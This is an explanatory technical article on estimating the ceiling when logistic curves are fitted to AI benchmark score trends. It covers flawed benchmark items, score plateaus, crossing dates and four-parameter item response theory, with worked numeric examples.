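# Estimating the Ceiling in Logistic Models of AI Capability Trends

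## Benchmark scores, logistic curves and crossing dates

Forecasters of AI progress often fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the test scores of successive AI models and read off the date at which it crosses a score of interest. The curve levels off towards an upper limit, called the ceiling, and the forecast date depends on the ceiling's value. The simplest choice is 100 percent, but many tests contain wrong answer keys or broken tasks, so even a perfect solver would score less. The forecaster then has to estimate, measure or assume the ceiling.

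### Pass rates and the reasons to extrapolate them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes benchmarks as the standard tool for measuring what an AI system can do. Where each answer is either right or wrong, the score is a pass rate, the share of questions the model gets right, which lies between 0 and 1. A model that solves 130 tasks out of 200 has a pass rate of 65 percent, or 0.65.

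Much of the interest in forecasting benchmark scores comes from concerns about safety. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that society needs to know when AI agents will reach critical capability thresholds so that it can prepare for the effects. Some developers have tied precautions to a pass rate. One policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commits a developer to a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations once its models exceed 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, part of which is reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, estimate when they expect to have a model above the highest risk tier that any of their models has reached. They must justify the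 estimate, which can be a range or a probability distribution.

Epoch AI, a research group, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, do much of the public tracking of AI trends. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how both track benchmark results and extrapolate from them. The benchmarks they use saturate quickly. Models have come close to the top score within months on benchmarks meant to last for years.

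### From a straight line to the logistic curve

Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 11.9 percent at the start of 2025 and 50 percent at the start of 2026. A straight line through the two points rises 38.1 percentage points a year. It passes 100 percent in late April 2027 and gives minus 26 percent for the start of 2024, but a pass rate can't be above 100 percent or below zero.

The reason for the bend is easy to state. While a benchmark is about as hard as the models can manage, better models score higher, roughly in proportion. A benchmark that is far too hard gives scores near 0 and one that is far too easy gives scores near 100, and further progress hardly shows at either end. With this argument Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, justify a curve that is nearly straight in the middle and flattens smoothly on both sides. The usual choice is the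 logistic function,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

which turns any number x, however large or small, into a number between 0 and 1. For a trend over time, x becomes k(t − t0), where t is the date, t0 is the date of the midpoint and k sets the speed of the rise. With t0 at the start of 2026 and k = 2 per year, the curve passes through the two scores above:

| Start of year | Straight line | Logistic curve | k(t − t0) |
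|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −26.2% | 1.8% | −4 |
| 2025 | 11.9% | 11.9% | −2 |
| 2026 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 2027 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 2 |
| 2028 | 126.2% | 98.2% | 4 |

The line and the curve agree at three of the five dates. A forecaster with data only from the middle of the rise would have little reason to prefer either, but the two give very different forecasts for 2028.

The last column of the table is the logit of the logistic score. The logit of a proportion p is log(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 88.1 percent means odds of about 7.4 to 1, and the logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. The logit is the inverse of the logistic function, so converting scores to logits turns a logistic trend into a straight line with slope k. The same increase in the logit can correspond to different increases in percentage points. The logit rises by 2 in each year from 2026 to 2028, but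 the score rises by 38 points in the first year and 10 in the second. Scores of exactly 0 and 100 percent have no finite logit, so the logistic curve never reaches them.

### The floor and the ceiling

Real benchmarks often have a narrower range than 0 to 100 percent. A model that guesses at random on four-option multiple-choice questions will score about 25 percent, and Ho and colleagues note that errors in a benchmark could hold scores below 100 percent. The gap at the top may be small or very large. METR, in a note on the limits of its own measurements, considers a benchmark on which broken tasks stop all models at 98 percent. Epoch AI uses an error rate of 43 percent for the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems.

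Two further parameters take care of this. The floor, c, is the score of a model with no relevant ability. The ceiling, d, is the score that the curve approaches as ability grows without limit. Squeezing the logistic curve into the space between them gives the four-parameter logistic curve, or 4PL:

y(t) = c + (d − c) σ(k(t − t0)).

Other AI papers use a curve of the same shape but label its parameters with different letters. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), for example, uses c for the height of the rise and d for the floor, and puts a model's prediction error on the horizontal axis instead of the date used in the formula above.

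Changing t0 shifts the whole curve left or right without changing its shape, so moving t0 half a year later makes every date read off the curve half a year later. Raising k makes the rise steeper and shorter. At k = 2 the curve takes about 2.2 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way between floor and ceiling, and at k = 4 it takes about 1.1 years. Raising c lifts the left end of the curve and barely changes the far right.

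Changing the ceiling, d, does the reverse and affects high scores more than low ones. If the ceiling in the example drops from 100 to 90 percent and nothing else changes, the curve falls by 9.8 points at the start of 2028 but only 0.2 points at the start of 2024. The score at t0 also changes, because it is always halfway between the floor and the ceiling. It is 50 percent only when the floor and ceiling are equally far from 50. With a floor of 25 percent and a ceiling of 90 percent, the score at t0 is 57.5 percent, and the steepest slope, k(d − c)/4, falls from 50 points a year to 32.5. The steepness visible on a graph therefore depends on c and d as well as k, so two curves with the same k can look quite different.

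### What the horizontal axis can measure

The release date is the most convenient variable because it is public. It doesn't directly affect what a model can do, but Pimpale and colleagues use it as a stand-in for algorithmic progress and computing power, which have both increased steadily over time.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is closer to a cause. Kearns reports that in 2024 David Owen compared ways to predict benchmark scores from compute and got the most accurate results from a logistic function of log compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also uses an S-curve in log compute, fitted to the scores near the top of the range at each level of compute to show the best that a given amount can achieve. The drawback of using compute is that the developers of most leading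 models no longer publish it.

A third option is to estimate each model's general ability from its results on other benchmarks. Ho and colleagues give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and set the expected score to σ(α(C − D)). They estimated all these values together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, so they fixed it by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the capability of the best models rose almost linearly, by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

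If capability rises by a steady g units a year, then α(C − D) rises by αg a year, and the score is again a logistic function of the date, with k = αg and t0 the date when C equals D. Forecasting capability first and converting it to a score therefore gives the same kind of curve as forecasting the score directly from the date, and it also requires a ceiling. But it can be more accurate. When Pimpale and colleagues fitted their methods to older models and tested them on newer ones, the typical error for leading models was 12.5 percentage points when they forecast scores directly from dates. It was 9.5 points when they used Elo ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and 8.2 when they used a single summary of each model's scores on several benchmarks. These figures are based on 38 models, few of them at the frontier.

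### Fitting the curve to noisy scores

Least squares, the simpler of the two common fitting methods, picks the parameter values that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the curve and the scores. A three-point miss therefore counts the same anywhere on the curve. Ho and colleagues fitted their model this way, with a small penalty on extreme parameter values.

Maximum likelihood picks the parameter values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives more weight to benchmarks with more questions, and to errors in the fit near 0 or 100 percent, where chance alone rarely moves a score far. Logistic regression is a form of maximum likelihood that assumes all attempts are independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call that assumption "certainly wrong" for METR's tasks, but add that the fitted curves may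 still be sound.

Benchmark scores vary by chance because the questions are a sample. If a model would solve a share p of a very large pool of similar questions, and the benchmark contains n of them, the pass rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 200 questions and a pass rate of 10 percent, that is √(0.1 × 0.9/200) = 0.021, or about 2.1 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 14 percent. At 50 percent, the standard error is larger, at 3.5 points. On the logit scale, however, the error is smaller at 50 percent, at about 0.14, than at 10 percent (0.24) or 98 percent (0.5). With k = 2, an error of 0.24 in the logit amounts to six weeks of progress. Adding questions reduces all these standard errors, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a faulty answer key if the new questions are as error-prone as the old.

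### Crossing dates, the frontier series and time horizons

The crossing date is the date at which a fitted trend reaches a chosen threshold. For a logistic curve from 0 to 1 it is t0 + logit(p)/k, where p is the threshold. In the running example the logit of 90 percent is 2.2, half of that is 1.1 years, and the curve crosses 90 percent in early February 2027. (A ceiling below 100 percent changes the formula and pushes the date back.)

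Forecasters usually want the crossing date of the best model, so they fit the curve to a frontier series, which records the best score any model has reached by each date. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* builds one by keeping only the models that scored strictly higher than every earlier release. This discards most of the data. It also favours lucky results, since a model can enter the series by chance as well as through real progress.

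In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best-tuned agents would reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs to repair, around March 2026. They chose 90 percent as a mark of strong performance and acknowledged that it was arbitrary. They refitted the curve to 10,000 random resamples of the data, which gave a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the central date was December 2026 and the interval ran from April 2026 to April 2029. Both intervals extend further after the central date than before it. Neither includes uncertainty about the ceiling, because the team fixed it at 1 for both benchmarks.

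Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's trend has this length on the vertical axis instead of a pass rate. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's time horizon at 4 minutes, which describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs. METR gets the horizon from a logistic curve too, fitting a separate curve for each model, with the success rate falling as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities that matter for AI research are still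 improving fast and are getting harder to measure.

Hours have no upper limit, so METR can fit an exponential trend to the horizons without a ceiling. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it does not fit a logistic trend because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because the left side of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". Pass rates do have an upper limit, and anyone who fits a four-parameter curve to them while they are still rising has to choose a value for that ceiling, d. Can the scores determine d, and how does the crossing date change if the chosen value is wrong?

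## What a ceiling below 100 percent can mean

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset. Anyone fitting a four-parameter logistic curve faces the same question, because the curve can represent a plateau only through a low ceiling, d. At least five things can flatten a series of scores, and in two of those cases a low d is a mistake.

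### Five causes of the same flattening

The simplest cause of a ceiling below 100 percent is a wrong answer key. If the key to an arithmetic question lists 24 when the right answer is 42, every model that answers correctly loses the mark, however capable it is.

Other tasks have no error in the answer key but, as graded, can be passed only by luck. SWE-bench Verified checks a repair by running tests that the model can't see. OpenAI describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails. The evaluator's computers can also cause failures. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its systems, for example because a test needs network access. If Epoch had kept them and every model had failed all 16, its ceiling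 would have been 96.8 percent. Models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one run on a different set-up, so the ceiling for the same tasks can depend on the set-up.

Strong models also sometimes fail on tasks well within their ability, perhaps by misreading an instruction or stopping too early. If that happens on 2 percent of tasks, however easy they are, the score approaches 98 percent. A later model may fail this way less often, so this ceiling can rise without anyone changing the test. Failures like these also affect time horizons, because the fitted slopes are very sensitive to results on very easy tasks, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

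Wrong answer keys, ungradable tasks and slips put a real upper limit on the score, so a forecaster should set d below 1 to allow for them. The other two causes leave d at 1. A benchmark may contain a group of solvable tasks that are much harder than the rest, so scores stall after models finish the easier ones. Or the models may be improving more slowly, in which case k has fallen and scores can still reach 100 percent, but later than a constant k would suggest.

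### What a flawed item costs

Suppose a share ε of a benchmark's items is flawed, and imagine a perfect solver that always gives the best answer to the question as written. It passes all the sound items, which contribute 1 − ε to its score. On the flawed items the grader accepts its answer with an average probability of q, which contributes another εq. The ceiling is the sum of the two:

d = 1 − ε + εq.

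The ceiling equals 1 − ε(1 − q), where ε is the share of items that are flawed and 1 − q is the chance of failing a flawed item. An audit that only counts flawed items measures ε but not q.

For free-response questions with a wrong key, q is close to 0, because a correct answer rarely matches an incorrect key. For multiple-choice questions, q depends on what is wrong with the question. The table shows the ceiling when 8 percent of the items have a given flaw.

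| Flaw | q | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Free response, wrong key | 0 | 92% |
| Four options, key points to a wrong one | 0 | 92% |
| Four options, none correct | 0.25 | 94% |
| Two correct options, key accepts one | 0.5 | 96% |
| Test too lenient | 1 | 100% |

Using 0.25 for a flawed question with four options is right only if the solver has to guess. When the correct answer is among the options but the answer key lists a different one, a perfect solver always picks the correct answer and gets no credit. A model that guesses at random still gets credit for a quarter of these questions, so the score on them falls from 25 percent to 0 as ability rises.

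If strong models also fail a share λ of the sound items through random slips, the ceiling becomes (1 − ε)(1 − λ) + εq. With 8 percent of items flawed (ε = 0.08), q = 0 and λ = 0.02, the ceiling is 90.2 percent.

Even in free-response tasks, a flaw doesn't always make passing impossible. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning included a recollection that the parameter was added in about version 4.1 of the software. This is an example of contamination, where the training data contain the answers or strong hints to them. Another flawed task described one bug but tested for three, so a solver could pass only by happening to fix all three. The value of q therefore depends partly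 on a model's training data and how it approaches a task, and it can change from one generation of models to the next.

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement, shows how large the effect can be. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If nobody could pass any of those, the ceiling would be 70 percent, but the best score on the public tasks had already risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. By the formula, a score of 80.3 percent requires a q of at least 0.34, even if the model passed every sound task. Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks have tests that check too little. Incomplete repairs can pass them, which inflates weaker models' scores, but correct repairs pass them too. These tasks count towards ε, but their q is 1, so they don't lower the ceiling.

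### A pause at 70 percent

An invented benchmark shows how solvable tasks can imitate a ceiling. It has 100 sound tasks, 70 easy and 30 very hard. Models improve at a constant speed of k = 3 per year and reach a 50 percent success rate on the easy tasks at the start of year 2 and on the hard ones at the start of year 6. The expected score in year t is

70σ(3(t − 2)) + 30σ(3(t − 6)).

| Start of year | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Score |
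|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 35.0% |
| 3 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 69.8 | 0.1 | 69.9% |
| 5 | 70.0 | 1.4 | 71.4% |
| 6 | 70.0 | 15.0 | 85.0% |
| 7 | 70.0 | 28.6 | 98.6% |

At the start of year 4, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 70 percent matches all four scores so far to within a tenth of a point. This is the same curve as in the column for the easy tasks, so it never rises above 70 percent. Over the next year the score rises by only one or two tasks, which the forecaster could easily attribute to chance. By the start of year 6, the curve is 15 points too low, because the plateau near 70 percent was temporary.

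A forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100 percent would make a different mistake, concluding from the same four scores that progress had almost stopped. The scores' logits rise by 2.8 in the first year, 1.3 in the second and 0.15 in the third, even though the models improved at the same speed throughout.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses separate terms for the two kinds of plateau. A benchmark has stagnated when its top models score too close together to tell apart, and it is saturated when those scores are also near the benchmark's ceiling. By the paper's measure, nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks showed saturation. However, Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimates of the ceilings and used the highest score so far as a stand-in, which would make the pause at 70 percent a ceiling by definition.

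Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models, divided by the standard error of that gap. If the five best models on the invented benchmark scored between 68 and 70 percent in year 4, the index would be 0.99, in the highest of its five bands. Akhtar and colleagues accept that the index can be high when scores are low, and that later kinds of model may overcome such a plateau. They add that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart because reliable estimates of noise and ceilings are rarely available.

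Grouping results by how long the tasks take a person can help separate difficulty from flaws in the benchmark. If nearly all the remaining failures are on tasks that take a skilled person many hours, difficulty is a likely cause. Failures on short tasks that the best models keep getting wrong point more towards flaws. Vals AI splits its SWE-bench Verified results this way, with 194 tasks in the group that takes a person less than 15 minutes, and finds the clearest differences between models on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour. Someone still has to read the failed tasks, though, because longer tasks also leave more room for vague instructions and over-strict tests.

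### An inference from four low plateaus

In an online forum post, one forecaster fitted a logistic curve and a cumulative Gaussian curve (the running total of a bell curve) to the score trends of each of four rankings. The forecaster left the ceilings free, hoping to find the share of tasks that no model could ever pass. All the fits levelled off below 80 percent, which, read literally, would mean that more than 20 percent of the tasks were unsolvable. The forecaster thought that figure far too high and found it more plausible that improvement was slowing and had pulled the fitted ceilings down.

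The argument holds only if the low plateaus are more than an accident of fitting. The agreement between the two kinds of curve adds little evidence for this, because a suitably scaled logistic and cumulative Gaussian never differ by more than about one percentage point. Fitting both to the same scores is almost fitting one curve twice. Agreement across the four rankings is better evidence, but if the same models lead all four, it is weaker than four independent results would be.

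Later scores on SWE-bench Verified, the only benchmark the forecaster named, provide a test of the argument. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent on it, an average over five trials according to *SWE-bench*, a set of notes on the model's system card. The forecaster was therefore right not to treat a level below 80 percent as the ceiling on that benchmark.

Under the mixture formula, a ceiling below 80 percent implies a flaw rate above 20 percent, because if ε(1 − q) is more than 0.2, ε must be too. Slips could account for a few of the missing points, which would lower this minimum flaw rate a little.

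Whether a flaw rate above 20 percent is implausible depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 percent for SWE-bench Verified, which its *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate* calls relatively low. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the grader rejected valid repairs on 1 of 27 issues, but such a small sample is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost 0 to 19 percent. The score of 93.9 percent is stronger evidence, because it leaves only about 6 percent of the marks out of reach. For SWE-Bench Pro and the original FrontierMath, however, the estimated flaw rates are both well above 20 percent.

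The forecaster also did not distinguish flawed tasks from unsolvable ones. According to OpenAI's audit, about 82 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks (16.4 percent) are flawed. If all of them were impossible to pass, the ceiling would be 83.6 percent. To score 93.9 percent, a model must pass at least 63 percent of the flawed tasks (q ≥ 0.63).

Some of those passes may come from memory. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem statement, for certain tasks. According to the summary in *SWE-bench*, Anthropic concluded from its own analysis that contamination does not explain Mythos Preview's improvement. This dispute hardly matters for forecasting the raw score, because a remembered solution counts the same as any other, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the score to measure programming skill.

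The weakest step is the last one, from "not flaws" to "slowing progress", because the forecaster compared only those two explanations. A group of much harder tasks or error in the fits would also have produced low plateaus. Scores on SWE-bench Verified did rise more slowly for a time, but then they sped up. Assuming a ceiling of 100 percent, the logit of the best score rose by about 0.35 in the six months to February 2026 and by another 1.3 by early April.

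The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, shows no lasting slowdown either. *Over eight months of progress in two* finds that growth in the index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is placed at Claude Opus 4.6. Growth increases in both cases, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the last one or two models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also describes a shift towards expecting much faster progress in some areas, though this is a judgement and not a measurement. There may still have been a short slowdown when the forecaster made the fits, but it did not keep SWE-bench Verified scores below 80 percent for long.

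The forecaster also suggested a more careful test. If the logarithm of the task length that models can handle grows at a constant rate, and the logarithms of a benchmark's task lengths are normally distributed, as they seem to be in SWE-bench Verified, the score should follow a symmetrical S-curve over time. The early part of the rise would then predict the rest, and a slowdown would stretch the right-hand side. The forecaster expected only a weak signal from any one benchmark and proposed combining several. That would reduce the noise, but a surplus of very long tasks also stretches the right-hand side, and a few percent of tasks that cannot be passed can look much the same until the scores stop rising. The forecaster would need to know the task lengths and the ceiling beforehand to interpret a stretched curve as a slowdown.

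## Ceilings for single questions in item response theory

A forecaster who sees only a benchmark's overall score can't tell wrong answer keys from hard questions, but the results on each question can help. If weak models pass a question about as often as they would by guessing, and strong models almost always fail it, the key may well be wrong. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational and psychological testing, uses such results to estimate the test-takers' abilities and the questions' properties together. Its four-parameter version gives each question its own ceiling.

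### From two parameters to four

The two-parameter model describes a test-taker by an ability, θ, and a question by a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The probability of a pass is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly, and the question's discrimination sets how quickly that chance rises with ability. Ho and colleagues' model has the same form, with benchmarks in place of questions.

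The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for lucky guesses. The four-parameter model also adds a ceiling, d:

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

This is the same curve as the logistic trend over time, with ability in place of the date, a in place of k and b in place of t0. The slipping parameter, 1 − d, is the chance that even a very able test-taker fails the question. For a question with a = 2 and b = 0, a floor of 25 percent and a ceiling of 95 percent give these probabilities:

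| Ability θ | Two parameters | With the floor | With the floor and ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.8% | 26.3% | 26.3% |
| −1 | 11.9% | 33.9% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 91.1% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 98.7% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 95.0% |

The ceiling, d, has almost no effect on a weak test-taker's chance of answering correctly, so nearly all the evidence about it comes from test-takers whose ability is well above the question's difficulty.

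### The average of the question ceilings

A test-taker's expected score on a benchmark of n questions is the average of the n pass probabilities. As ability grows without limit, σ(a(θ − b)) approaches 1 for every question with a positive discrimination, and the pass probability approaches that question's d. The expected score therefore approaches

(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n,

so the benchmark's ceiling is the average of its questions' ceilings. If the d values reflect only flaws in the questions, this is also the score of a perfect solver. If they also include slips by today's strong models, a perfect solver would do better. The earlier formula for flawed items, 1 − ε + εq, is a special case in which the sound questions have d = 1 and the flawed ones have an average d of q.

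Modelling each question separately also distinguishes hard questions from flawed ones, which the overall score can confuse. A very hard but sound question has a high b and a d of 1, so it counts in full towards the ceiling even if no model can pass it yet. In the invented benchmark of 70 easy and 30 very hard tasks, the true d values average 100 percent even while scores are paused at 70 percent. But someone fitting the four-parameter model during that pause would have hardly any passes on the 30 hard tasks, and therefore little evidence about their ceilings.

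### Barton and Lord's fourth parameter

Researchers originally added the fourth parameter because able people sometimes fail easy questions, and in a model without a ceiling such a failure is strong evidence of low ability. Suppose a test has ten easy questions with b = −2 and ten hard ones with b = 2, all with a = 1.5 and no guessing. Under the two-parameter model, someone who passes all the easy questions and half the hard ones has an estimated ability of 2.01, and one slip on an easy question lowers the estimate to 1.74. If every question has a ceiling of 98 percent, the same slip lowers the estimate only from 2.03 to 2.00.

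Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, compared the three- and four-parameter models on four data sets. The fourth parameter raised the likelihood in only two of them, and the students' ability estimates generally stayed the same. According to *Marginalized Maximum a Posteriori Estimation for the 4-Parameter Logistic Model*, by Meng, Xu and colleagues, Barton and Lord set d to fixed values slightly below 1, using the same value for every question, instead of estimating it. Had they estimated d, the maximum likelihood could not have fallen, because the fit could have returned to d = 1. Their result is therefore evidence against a small slip rate common to all questions, but much weaker evidence about a test in which most questions are sound and a few have the wrong key.

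Research on the model then stagnated for about 25 years until work on psychopathology revived it in 2003, according to *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*. People with severe symptoms may be reluctant to report them, so even they don't always give the answer that indicates the disorder.

In *Estimation of a four-parameter item response theory model*, Loken and Rulison (2010) generated data from a four-parameter model and fitted models with two, three and four parameters to them. The four-parameter model fitted best overall, but the ability estimates from all three models correlated almost perfectly. At both ends of the scale, however, the confidence intervals from the two- and three-parameter models contained the true ability less often than they should.

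### Errors at the top of the ability scale

A small calculation shows how both findings can be true. Suppose all the questions have b = 0, a = 1.5 and a ceiling of 98 percent, but an analyst assumes a ceiling of 100 percent. The table gives the ability the analyst would infer from each test-taker's expected score.

| True ability | Expected score | Inferred ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | −0.03 |
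| 1 | 80.1% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 93.4% | 1.76 |
| 3 | 96.9% | 2.30 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 2.52 |

The inferred abilities are in the right order and have a correlation of 0.97 with the true ones, but the last is about 1.5 units too low. On a test of 1,000 such questions, the analyst would calculate a standard error of 0.14 for that value, so the 95 percent interval would be about 2.2 to 2.8, which excludes the true value of 4. The wrong ceiling hides the fact that the questions are too easy to measure such an able test-taker precisely. With the correct ceiling, the standard error at that ability is about 1.3.

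The error may not matter much in a school test, where few students are at the extremes. But frontier AI models, which forecasters care about most, are almost by definition at the top of the scale. In the table, progress from 3 to 4 looks like an increase of only 0.22, so steady improvement would seem to slow sharply.

The gap between ability and difficulty can be this large on real benchmarks. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fitted a four-parameter model to the results of 12 language models on 11 benchmarks. The hardest questions rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, but the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had estimated abilities well above 3.0.

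### What unlimited data could determine

A statistical model is identifiable if no two sets of parameter values give the same probabilities for all possible results. If it isn't, even unlimited data can't show which set is right.

The answers alone can't determine the scale of ability. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves each θ − b unchanged, and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention, usually by giving ability a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change c or d, so the choice doesn't matter here.

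A trade-off between the floor or ceiling and the rest of the curve is more serious. Suppose 60 percent of test-takers pass a question that nobody can guess. It could be that 60 percent have mastered it and never slip, or that 75 percent have mastered it and slip one time in five. Noventa, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models*, explain this trade-off using knowledge space theory, which describes people by the set of questions they have mastered. IRT normally assumes that answers are independent once ability is known. In knowledge space theory, this means that any combination of mastered questions is possible, so adding or removing a single question always gives another possible combination. A change in a question's guessing or slipping probability can then cancel out a change in the probability that people have mastered it.

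The ambiguity can extend to a whole test. If every question has a = 1 and c = 0, the following changes leave all the pass probabilities exactly as they were, for any positive number m smaller than every e^(−θ):

e^(−θ*) = e^(−θ) − m,  e^(−b*) = e^(−b) + m,  d* = d/(1 + me^b).

With m = 0.25, the two columns below are equally good descriptions of the same three AI models and two questions.

| | Ceilings of 100% | Lower ceilings |
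|---|---|---|
| Abilities of the three models | −1, 0, 1 | −0.90, 0.29, 2.14 |
| Difficulties of the two questions | 0, 1 | −0.22, 0.48 |
| Ceilings of the two questions | 100%, 100% | 80%, 59.5% |
| Pass probabilities, easier question | 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1% | 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1% |
| Pass probabilities, harder question | 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0% | 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0% |

The benchmark's ceiling is 100 percent in one column and about 70 percent in the other. A stronger model with an 81 percent chance of passing the easier question would rule out the second column, but the results of these three models cannot.

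The table depends on equal discriminations. If two questions have different discriminations, no single change to the abilities can leave both pass probabilities unchanged. Noventa and colleagues conclude that the four-parameter model is identifiable if at least two questions differ in discrimination, at least two test-takers differ in ability, and c and d are constants that don't depend on ability. The ability scale must also be fixed, and there must be enough data, which with only two questions means at least six test-takers. An earlier result by Ogasawara (2017) also required all the floors or all the ceilings to be known in advance, which Noventa and colleagues argue is unnecessary.

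These minimum numbers are far too small for useful estimates. If the discriminations are nearly equal, the test is close to the unidentifiable case, and very different ceilings fit almost equally well. Noventa and colleagues suggest that this may contribute to the unstable estimates that researchers have reported for decades. They also quote an observation that Robert Mislevy made in 1986 about the three-parameter model: different parameter values can produce similar curves over the range of abilities in the sample. In that model the floor is hard to estimate for easy questions, because few test-takers are weak enough to need to guess. The ceiling has the same problem with hard questions, because few test-takers are strong enough to come near it. (A ceiling fitted to a benchmark's scores over time has the same weakness, usually with far fewer data.)

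### Mixtures, priors and large samples

One way to make the estimation easier is to treat each answer as the result of two steps. In the version by Meng and colleagues, a test-taker is "capable" of answering a question with probability σ(a(θ − b)). A capable test-taker then passes with probability d and an incapable one with probability c. Adding the two routes to a pass gives

P = dσ(a(θ − b)) + c(1 − σ(a(θ − b))),

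which is the four-parameter curve in another form. Nobody observes who was capable, so the algorithm alternates between two calculations. It uses the current parameter values to work out how likely each test-taker is to have been capable, given the answer. Then it updates the parameters as if those probabilities were observed counts.

If N is the expected number of capable test-takers and R the expected number of those who passed, the updated ceiling is

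d = (R + s − 1)/(N + s + t − 2).

The numbers s and t come from the prior, a distribution that describes what the researcher believes about d before seeing the answers. With s = t = 1, the prior has no effect and d is the pass rate among the capable.

Loken and Rulison used s = 17 and t = 5 for the ceiling, according to Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) in *Gibbs-Slice Sampling Algorithm for Estimating the Four-Parameter Logistic Model*. In the formula above, that prior is equivalent to adding 20 capable test-takers, 16 of whom passed. The estimated ceiling is then 99.9 percent if 5,000 capable students all pass a question, but 28/32, or 87.5 percent, if 12 capable AI models all pass it. Zhang and colleagues repeat a warning by the statistician Steven Culpepper that a strong prior centred on the wrong value can cause serious errors. This danger is clearly greater with a dozen test-takers than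 with thousands.

Guo, Sun and Li (2026), in *The No-U-Turn sampler and its mixture-modeling revision*, tested three estimation methods on simulated answers from 2,500 and 5,000 people. They used a close relative of the logistic model that is based on the normal distribution. All three methods were clearly more accurate with the larger sample, and they conclude that the model is better suited to samples above 5,000. The slipping parameters were much harder to recover in a simulated psychological test than in an educational one, partly because the psychological test had more difficult questions.

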